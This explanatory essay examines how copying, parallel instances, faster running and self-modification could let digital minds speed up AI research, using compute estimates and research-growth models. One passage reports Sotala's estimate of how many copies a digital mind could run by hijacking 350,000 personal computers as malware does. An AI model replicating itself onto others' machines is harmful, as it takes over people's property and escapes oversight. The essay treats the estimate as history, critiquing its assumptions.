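# How copying, self-modification and parallel instances could let digital minds speed up AI research

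## What is a digital mind, and what could it do that a human researcher cannot?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It can be an artificial intelligence (AI), which people program or train, or an upload, a hypothetical program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) treats the two together because both are software, and people can duplicate software, run many copies at once, speed it up and edit it, none of which they can do with a brain.

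These abilities matter a great deal if the work is research on AI itself. A human scientist needs decades of upbringing and schooling, works in one place at a time and cannot rewrite their own brain. If a digital mind could do the same research, its owners could copy it as fast as they could find computers to run the copies. The research might then yield better digital minds, which would do better research. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed this loop since the 1960s. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the automation of AI research by AI "has only just begun".

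A digital mind could speed up AI research without being conscious, because the pace of research depends on what a system produces. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) likewise measures intelligence wholly by behavior for the purposes of his argument.

### How a trained model is stored, copied and run

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's output improves. The result is, in practice, a file. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) gives the size of the larger version of its V4 model as 1.6 trillion parameters, another word for weights. The model uses about 49 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Anyone can download the weights and code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026),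 in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, recorded the size of an updated version released in August as 1.7 trillion parameters and 893 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. A connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer the file in about twelve minutes, and the copy is exact.

The file does nothing until an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialized chips and supplies some text. The network then produces the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. An instance is one such run, with its own text and task. Many instances can share a single loaded set of weights, so a second instance needs more chip time and memory but not necessarily a second copy of the file.

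An agent is an instance that acts over many steps with tools, for example by writing code and running it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold, runs the tools and returns the results. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that each result is added to the end of the agent's context, the text it is working from, and that the model has to take all the earlier text into account for every later token.

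An agent's knowledge is therefore split between its weights, which hold what it learned in training and are the same for every instance, and its context, which holds what this instance has read and found out since its task began. To avoid processing the whole context again at each step, the software keeps intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes saving this cache to disk. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the system loads the saved state and recomputes only a small remainder. A dozen agents can then start from the same long stretch of reading, which the system has processed only once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the newer model needs about a quarter of the working cache and an eighth of the saved cache that V4-Flash needed for a text of the same length. DeepSeek's engineers were trying to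 cut the cost of serving long texts, but the same mechanism can copy an agent along with what it has learned during its task.

Sotala counts nine months of gestation and then close to two or three decades before a person can do productive work, with child-rearing costs in the United States of $216,000 to $252,000 over the first 18 years. Each additional human researcher takes as much time and money again. Training a large model is also expensive, but the developer pays for it only once. After that, each additional copy costs only the hardware needed to run it.

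### Copying, parallel running, self-modification and speed

Discussions of digital minds often treat several abilities as one, though they affect research in different ways. Copying produces more researchers without training each one, but the copies do no research until they run. Running them in parallel lets them work at the same time, which requires hardware for each instance and a problem that can be divided into parts. A laboratory with one small computer could store a thousand copies but would have to run them in turn.

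A digital mind might modify itself to change what it can do, either by replacing one of its algorithms with a better one or by producing an altered version of itself. Gains from better software can be very large. Sotala cites a US presidential advisory council's report on a benchmark production planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Production planning software is not a mind, so the figures show only how far software can improve in a favorable case. Copying makes any such improvement more valuable, because every later copy starts with it.

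Serial speed is the number of successive steps of thought that one mind completes in a given time. A mind with twice the serial speed of a human brain would live through two seconds for each of ours. Sotala notes that even a 10% advantage adds more than an extra month per year.

Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering, helps show how running more copies of a mind differs from running one mind faster. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, then n processors finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one. When nine-tenths of the job can run in parallel, a thousand processors give a speedup of just under ten, because the last tenth still has to happen in order. Suppose a better training method takes twenty experiments, each designed using the results of the one before. A thousand copies would still have to run them in order. A faster mind would shorten the thinking between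 experiments, though not the experiments themselves, and a more capable mind might need only eight of them. More copies can still help with larger problems. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that the part of the work that grows is the part that can run in parallel.

### How the idea developed

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument from design ability in 1965. In a passage quoted by Chalmers, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument doesn't involve copying, but Good did consider parallel hardware. In a remark included in organism.earth's collection of his quotations,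 he thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", even though computers might have a pulse rate a million times the brain's.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff pointed out that the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal to train but the next would cost very little, because the contents of its memory could be copied quickly to another machine. He thought that within about ten years of the first machine with human-level ability in science, people could build ten thousand duplicates, enough to match the whole community of computer scientists.

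Solomonoff then wrote two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with the human community at the start counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The first equation, dc/dt = Rx, means that money buys researchers at the current price. The second, d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where A is a constant, means that a larger community makes the price fall faster. Under these equations, c reaches infinity in a finite time. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, that time is 11.11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

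Solomonoff's equations include the size of a community, c, but no variable for how quickly each member thinks. Chalmers and Sotala nevertheless both cite his essay as a source of the "speed explosion", in which faster computers make for faster researchers, who design still faster computers. Chalmers adds in a footnote that Solomonoff also discusses a "population explosion", which is the better name for what the equations describe. In an afterthought, Solomonoff preferred one large mind to many small ones. He argued, without offering any measurement, that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times the science, because its parts would have access to each other in full detail while two scientists exchange only words.

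In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered what would happen if emulated people could be copied. A copy would need no upbringing or job training. It would start out identical to the original, and the two would diverge as their experiences differed. Hanson was mainly interested in wages and population, but one of his points is relevant to research. A large family of copies would have less diversity of thought, which could put it at a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity.

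Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, saw what saving a mind's state would allow. An operator could store an emulated worker at its most rested and alert, start a copy for a short task, delete it afterwards and start a fresh one for the next. For a longer job the operator would take a new snapshot once the worker had absorbed the background. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Copies could also serve as experimental subjects: try different changes on thousands or millions of them, test the results and use the best as the template for the next generation. (Such groups of copies, ready to sacrifice members for a shared aim, also worried him.)

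In the same year Chalmers broke Good's argument into premises and identified the one it depends on most. This premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. It may not hold, since a 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after.

### Sotala's classification and a list from 2026

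Sotala sorts the possible advantages of digital minds into four groups. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital intelligence has over biological intelligence and that grow with computing power. The two lists only partly overlap.

| Sotala's group | What it contains | Nearest entries in Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware advantages | Faster serial processing; more parallel processing and memory | Input and output speed; internal processing speed; working memory and memorization; substrate independence (moving to another computer, perhaps while running) |
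| Self-improvement advantages | Better algorithms; new specialized mental modules; adjustable motivation | None |
| Cooperative advantages | Copying; perfect cooperation; better communication; transfer of skills | Lossless replication; high-bandwidth sharing of experience |
| Human handicaps | Biases that come from limited computing capacity, from imagining other minds as human, and from social motives | None |

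The cells are empty because of how the DeepMind researchers chose their entries. More computing power lets an owner run more copies or run them faster, but knowing how to improve a mind's design takes more than computing power. The researchers discuss self-improvement elsewhere, as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Sotala made a similar distinction. Some advantages in his survey depend on how fast hardware improves, and many of the others depend on how easily someone can understand and modify a mind.

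The later list, by Genewein and colleagues, is more optimistic than Sotala's about how easily digital minds could share what they learn. Sotala thought that minds could pass skills to each other to the extent that skills come in separable modules, which somebody would have to identify. Genewein and colleagues describe a cruder method that doesn't require identifying modules. Instances of the same network can pool the adjustments that training would make to their weights, so that each instance benefits from what the others have encountered. Copying the whole memory state doesn't require identifying modules either. They caution that watching a record of another agent's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make such decisions. They also list disadvantages of digital hardware, including that analog computation could in principle use less energy.

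The last row is now less plausible than the others. Sotala supposed that an AI might have no human biases to begin with. But developers now train models on huge amounts of human writing, which, as Genewein and colleagues observe, seems to give them human abstractions. The models probably pick up some human biases too.

### Uploads and artificial systems

Both kinds of digital mind could be copied, run in parallel and sped up. They differ in how people would make them and how easy they would be to improve.

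An upload would be made by scanning a brain and modeling its small parts. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it is written in. The technology does not exist. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* treats neuroscience as the hard part, because researchers have very limited ways to observe what a brain does, and guesses that present-day computers could already run the simulation. Sotala reports an estimate that an upload running in real time would need 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second, compared with older guesses of 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ for an AI. The upload figure is higher because an emulation has to reproduce all the relevant detail of a brain, while the designers of an AI can use any method that works.

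Brain emulation could copy a mind without anyone understanding how it works, so whoever made the first upload would have little idea how to improve it. Shulman expected most alterations to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, with only an occasional improvement. Chalmers asked more generally whether a method of producing intelligence is "extendible", meaning that it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, because copying a brain more faithfully would not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Emulated researchers might still help by running fast or in large groups until they found an extendible method.

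Sotala expected artificial systems to have the advantage here, because their builders could design them to be easy to understand and change. Such a system might also read its own design documents. Today's networks only partly fit that description. People write the architecture and the training procedure, and DeepSeek publishes a description of its own. But training produced the 1.6 trillion numbers in its model, and no document explains what each one does. In that respect a trained network resembles an upload, whose makers would also have a working mind without fully understanding how it works.

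A digital mind is still much easier to extend than a human one. Chalmers argued that if machine learning produced a human-level AI, people would soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer. Developers could do this because they know the learning method, even if they don't understand every weight in the resulting system. Improvement would be slower if general intelligence turned out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, a possibility that Sotala takes seriously. Even then, a digital mind could try variations on its own design and keep the ones that worked.

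## How many copies of an AI researcher could be run?

The number of instances that can work at the same time is the computing power available for running trained models divided by the computing power that one instance needs. For language models, both are conveniently measured in tokens per second. If a fleet of chips can generate T tokens per second and each instance generates s, the fleet can run N = T/s instances.

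Training a network takes far more computing power than running one instance of it, so the hardware that trained a model can then run many instances at once. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes two arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weight. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. In another 90 days, the same chips could process three times as many tokens, or about 11.6 million a second. If each instance reads and writes a total of 100 tokens a second, the developer can run about 116,000 instances. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, because a model ten times as large would need ten times the hardware to train on the same text in 90 days. Real fleets run fewer instances than this, because a chip that is writing text often spends much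 of its time waiting for data from memory.

### A worked example

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could write. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and each request had 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, they could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens to read, the figure falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million. The middle case is close to what agents do today. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a hardware benchmark that replays real coding-agent sessions, in which the average request has about 27,000 tokens to read.

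Suppose a company has a tenth of these chips, enough to write 600 million tokens a second. OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and running models for its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If this company does the same, it has 300 million tokens a second for running models. If customers use nine-tenths of that, 30 million are left for the company's own research agents. At 35 tokens a second each, which Epoch treats as the slowest speed that users will accept, the company can run about 860,000 instances.

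The company's share of the chips and the research agents' share of its output are invented round numbers. The calculation also assumes that every chip is always busy, that no agent waits for a tool to finish, and that a model good enough to do AI research needs no more compute to run than Kimi K2.6.

| Change to one assumption | Instances |
|---|---|
| None | 860,000 |
| The company has all the chips, not a tenth | 8.6 million |
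| Research agents get 1% of the output, not 10% | 86,000 |
| Each token takes ten times as much computing power | 86,000 |
| Each instance writes 350 tokens a second, not 35 | 86,000 at most |
| Each request has 128,000 tokens to read, about five times as many | 71,000 |

Changing most inputs tenfold changes the estimated number of copies tenfold. Text length has a more than proportional effect, because reading about five times as much text cuts the number of copies to a twelfth.

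The number of instances also differs from the number of human workers they equal. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares two ways of converting tokens into human labor. The first uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch puts at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for programming tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day of such tasks. The research agents in the example write about 2.6 trillion tokens a day, which equals 10.8 million workers by the first method and 320,000 to 3.2 million by the second. Both estimates apply only to work that the model can do.

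### More instances or faster ones

An operator can use the same chips to run many slow instances or fewer fast ones. To write a token, the chips must read the network's weights from memory. One reading can serve many instances, so operators process them together in a batch. Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 on requests with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. A batch of B instances takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds to move the data and 1.5B milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The two can overlap, so the batch takes as long as the slower one.

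| Instances in the batch | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 87 | 1,100 | 95,000 |
| 869 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 8,690 | 77 | 667,000 |

Above 869 instances, running ten times as many makes each one a tenth as fast, so the rack's total output stays the same. Below that number, a small gain in speed requires a large loss of output. Cutting the batch from 869 to 87 makes each instance only 1.4 times as fast and loses six-sevenths of the rack's output.

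Real racks are slower than this. When Epoch compared its model with measurements, it had to add a delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, which alone would hold an instance below 200 tokens a second. Operators can recover some speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This can roughly triple generation speed.

An instance running at 35 tokens a second already writes about four times as fast as Epoch estimates that humans think. A laboratory with thousands of unrelated bugs to fix would do best with large batches. If each step of the work depends on the last, the laboratory might run far fewer instances so that each one is faster. Hardware buyers face the same choice, so Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can sustain at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second.

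### Population estimates since 2012

Sotala made an early estimate of how many copies of itself a digital mind could run by breaking into other people's computers. The estimate started from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science. Its 290,000 active machines performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.4 billion each. Sotala supposed that personal computers would become a hundred times as powerful and that the mind could hijack 350,000 of them, the number one study gave for the best malware authors of the day. Together those machines would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each mind needed 10¹³ operations a second, they could run 12,000 copies.

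The last number was a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The whole network could not run even one upload that needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, the low end of the range Sotala reports for uploads. Sotala's estimate also leaves out memory. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up about 500 gigabytes even in compressed form, far more than an ordinary personal computer can hold in working memory.

Recent estimates start from the computing power in data centers. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the size of OpenAI's digital workforce. It calculated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. Using this and usage figures, it estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then combined two ways of converting this output into human labor and got about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval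 from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch also tried dividing the same computing power by that of a human brain, taken as 10¹⁵ operations a second, and got only about 100,000. The choice of method can therefore change the estimate about as much as a large change in hardware would.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to support a scenario of very fast AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI for research, at 50 times human thinking speed. Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) estimates how many agents the whole world's hardware could run. It multiplies the number of chips that manufacturers could build from the high-speed memory due to ship from 2025 through 2027 by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's most capable models,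 the agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents, since an agent that never stops works 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour week. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

Most of the difference between 12,000 and these figures comes from hardware. The racks in the worked example can perform about 4 × 10²² low-precision operations a second, about 350,000 times as many as Sotala's network of hijacked computers.

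### How the population grows without new chips

If researchers halve the computing power needed for the same work, twice as many instances can run on the same hardware. Two common ways of measuring such gains give very different answers.

One approach is to track prices. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 13-fold a year on average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this decline as faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. Rates vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one set of estimates in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024.

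The other way is to estimate the computing cost directly. According to Genewein and colleagues, each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power and models run roughly three times as efficiently. They multiply the two and conclude that the compute cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year.

Prices can fall faster because they include more than computing, and competition can force a seller to accept a smaller profit. Epoch guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models, while the maker of Kimi K2.6 sells close to cost. A company that gave up a 50% margin would halve its price without running any more instances, and it could do so only once. A benchmark price is also set by the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and a small model may match an older, larger one on a test without matching it in research.

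Even the fourfold figure is too high for a fixed set of chips, because it includes gains from better hardware. Existing chips benefit only from the threefold yearly improvement in efficiency, which would increase the 860,000 instances in the worked example to 7.7 million in two years. Mistakenly using the 13-fold price decline would give 145 million.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, describe a much larger increase on fixed hardware. They imagine a company that replaces each of 1,000 researchers with 30 AI systems thinking at 30 times human speed. If those 30,000 systems improved the software by the equivalent of a millionfold increase in computing power, the company might have 30 million systems thinking at 120 times human speed. Running a thousand times as many systems at four times the speed would use a factor of 4,000, and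 the rest of the gain would make each system more capable.

### What limits the population

By Epoch AI's figures, each instance needs about 280 megabytes of working cache for 8,000 tokens, so a rack with 13.4 terabytes of memory can hold about 46,000 instances after loading the weights. At 128,000 tokens per instance, it can hold about 2,900. Memory speed is also a constraint, and often sets the limit before arithmetic speed does. AI chips used more than 90% of the world's output of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and prices jumped early in 2026.

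For this reason Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by their arithmetic performance. Li found that on this measure the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. But manufacturers cannot increase supply at will. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

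The chips also need electricity. OpenAI's fleet required about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Artificial Analysis ranks systems by agents per megawatt because it expects power to be the scarce resource.

Unless it rents more chips, a developer that wants to run more research agents must take chips from other uses. The largest of these is serving customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that customers' demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic had already reduced quotas at busy hours. Experiments also need chips, so a developer that gave all its chips to its agents would leave them unable to test their ideas. The developer could rent more, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that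 the leading developers use less than half of the world's supply.

Genewein and colleagues warn that better models may cost more to run, which could offset much of the gain from efficiency. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5 as Kimi's maker charged for K2.6. If Epoch's guess about profit margins is right, GPT-5.5 perhaps used about four times as much computing power per token, which would cut the 860,000 instances to about 230,000. The first model to match the best human researchers might also do so by generating a great many tokens on each problem. Its owner could then run far fewer human equivalents than a simple count of instances suggests, at least until someone found a way to get the same results with less computing power.

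### Hardware overhang and the wage of a copy

A hardware overhang exists when there are enough computers to run many digital minds before anyone has the software. Hanson thought this likely for uploads, because understanding the brain might take longer than building a computer as powerful as one. People also keep finding better uses for old machines. A programmer in 1994 could do much more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could. With a large overhang, the population could at first grow as fast as operators could load the new software, without waiting for factories to build more chips. Today's data centers would provide an overhang for any new model that runs on existing chips, though its owner would have to take those chips off their present work.

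Hanson then asked when the copying would stop. Suppose an upload works as a contract lawyer and is willing to make a copy whenever the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Copying continues as long as lawyers earn more than the least such an upload will accept, and each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down towards that minimum. By the time the wage reaches it, many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs and copies of one person make up a large share of the profession. This can happen even if most uploads refuse to take part, because a single willing one can fill the market. Sotala expects the wage to fall to the cost of maintaining the hardware.

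Hanson allowed for some exceptions. New workers take time to learn a job, and a family of copies could agree to limit its numbers to keep its price up, much as a software company charges more than the cost of making another copy.

Today's models earn no wages, so their owners decide how many copies to run. A company gains from adding research copies until another copy's work would be worth less than what the same chips could earn from customers. The faster extra copies stop being useful, the sooner that happens. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 could already do a programming task for $1 to $10 that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100.

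The price of AI work can fall to its running cost only if chips are plentiful. The shortage that Epoch expected in May would raise the price of large models, but Li and Bye thought there could be a glut by the end of 2027. If a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' recent growth suggests revenue of about $1 trillion. If customers did not buy the rest, the owners would have a lot of spare capacity to run AI researchers.

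## How much more research would more copies produce?

If two research teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing, because everyone can use an idea once somebody has found it. A company that can run a million AI researchers therefore needs a million different tasks for them. A factory owner, by contrast, can at least double output by doubling the workers, machines and materials, since the new half can do exactly what the old half does. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, concludes that extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have the researchers do them at the same time and combine the results.

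### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the simplest limit on the speedup from adding workers. If 90% of the work can be done in parallel, ten workers give a speedup of 5.3, a hundred give 9.2, and the speedup never exceeds 10 however many are added.

A manager with a hundred workers would gain far more by reorganizing the job than by hiring. Adding 900 workers would raise the speedup from 9.2 to 9.9. Making 99% of the work parallel would raise it to 50 with the original hundred workers.

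The law assumes that workers can divide the parallel part perfectly, with no overlap, but researchers often repeat each other's work.

### The research equation

Economists usually model the pace of research with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is the amount of research effort at a given moment, and δ is a constant that converts effort into progress.

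The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, sets the duplication penalty, with a smaller λ meaning a heavier penalty. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort gives only ten times the progress, because the square root of 100 is 10.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β), which falls as technology advances unless effort increases. If β is 1 and λ is 0.5, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, and restoring it takes four times the effort. Tadepalli mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Together β and λ determine whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress, but the immediate effect of adding copies depends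 only on λ.

The penalty comes from agents duplicating each other's work. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally promising ideas and each agent picks one at random, without knowing what the others have picked. On average, 100 agents try 95 different ideas, 1,000 agents try 632, and 10,000 agents try nearly all of them. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 multiplies the number of ideas tried by about 10.5, close to what the equation gives with λ at 0.5. If the agents kept a shared list of who was trying what, the first 1,000 would each try a different idea.

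Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology in general, which would turn a hundredfold increase in effort into 32-fold progress. An exponent of 0.3 would give only fourfold progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three areas of AI research and gets 1.40. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, with no loss from researchers getting in each other's way. More likely, the data cannot separate λ from the other parameters. Tadepalli points out that historical growth rates identify them only in combination, and the estimates that Chan and colleagues use measure research labor by counting people who have published papers.

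### Is there a ceiling on useful researchers?

The research equation allows progress to be arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers, however small λ is. Trammell finds this implausible, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. But if the existing engineers could do it in a year, the equation with λ at 0.5 implies that 2.8 billion times as many could do it in ten minutes.

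Trammell's model therefore also includes parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing research into parts, doing them at the same time and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Another would be an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. In the model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the available research effort and the amount that current parallelization technology can use. If a company could run 860,000 agents but had tools to coordinate only 50,000, the other 810,000 would add nothing until the tools improved.

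What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast the tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the standard equation gives the right answer. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology as a whole, progress keeps accelerating, though less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

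Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to organize them. If so, we could learn little about the ceiling from past data. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while an automated workforce might grow that much in months or years.

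The argument that some ceiling exists is strong, but Trammell has no estimate of how high it is. If today's tools could usefully employ ten million agents, the ceiling might not matter for years. Trammell accepts that parallelization limits may not delay anything, and proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem to see when adding more stops helping. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a more gradual limit. A growing population of AI researchers might do the most easily divided work first, so each increase in numbers would help less than the last.

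### Waiting for experiments and coordinating work

According to Trammell, one of two reasons AI research is hard to parallelize is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen in order. Each adjustment to a network's weights during training starts from the result of the previous one, so a training run takes time even on a very large number of chips. More chips can run more experiments at once, but shortening any one experiment takes faster chips or a better method.

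Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can last three months or more. Suppose a project needs nine months of thinking and programming, followed by a three-month training run. Even if unlimited copies could do the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take three months, so it would go only four times as fast. Researchers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either approach could shorten the wait.

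Even with many more chips, a laboratory could not run every possible experiment at once, so researchers would still have to use earlier results to decide what to try next. Trammell considers a network of 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, which has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. He calculates that a device storing them all with today's technology would be so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

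How much more research extra copies would produce depends on the problem. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which considers when a crash program to build human-level AI might work, argues that extra money helps most when researchers have several separate approaches to try, and less when they must solve one problem before they can start on the next. AI research contains both kinds of work, and nobody has measured the proportions.

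The other reason is that researchers have to coordinate. They have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, move people to the most promising work and fit the pieces together. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million, which is too many for everyone to talk to everyone else. A shared log takes less communication, but it gets longer as more agents write in it. If each of 1,000 agents adds a 100-token summary, every agent has 100,000 tokens to read. In the estimate from Epoch AI's figures, increasing the text for each request from 25,000 tokens to 128,000 cut the number of instances to a twelfth. Processing the log once for all the agents would recover part of that loss.

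Better organization can reduce the effort agents spend on coordination, but it cannot shorten a training run. A laboratory whose agents keep repeating each other's work should improve its tools for dividing tasks, while one whose agents are mostly waiting for results should look for quicker experiments.

A laboratory can also run fewer agents at higher speed. As long as experiments keep up, an agent that works twice as fast completes twice as many successive steps, with no duplication penalty. Progress is then roughly proportional to s × N^λ for N agents working at speed s. In Epoch AI's model, a rack of chips can run 869 agents at 770 tokens a second each, or 8,690 agents at 77. The smaller group makes faster progress with any λ below 1. Cutting the group further, to 87 agents at 1,100 tokens a second, speeds up progress only if λ is below about 0.15, so a laboratory would want hundreds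 of agents on that rack even with a fairly heavy penalty.

### Copies compared with human teams

Copies have some clear advantages as colleagues. Trammell notes that new instances can start with identical weights and contexts and can exchange code, experiment logs and other data without years of education or onboarding. He expects the switch from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time increase in the number who can usefully work together. AI researchers presumably also wouldn't leave to found competing companies, and in some growth models, keeping researchers from leaving helps a great deal.

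Hiring usually lowers average quality, because a company that has already taken the best candidates has to choose from the rest. Copying avoids this decline, since every copy of an excellent researcher is as good as the original. The decline probably accounts for some of the duplication penalty in historical data, and if so, the penalty for copies would be smaller than the historical one.

The main disadvantage of copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. Hanson raised the problem for families of uploads in 1994, and Trammell considers it a severe limitation of today's models. Trammell writes that even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their similarity could slow them down, because a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the example with 1,000 ideas, suppose all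 the agents choose only from the same 50. Then 100 agents will try about 43 different ideas, and no number of agents will try more than 50.

A shared list would stop them from repeating one another but would not make them consider the other 950 ideas. The developer would need agents with different tastes to do that. Trammell expects this to become possible, because developers can train copies of a network in different directions much more easily than anyone can change a human brain. AI teams might eventually be more varied than human ones. But differently trained copies would no longer have the same weights, so they would communicate less easily than identical copies.

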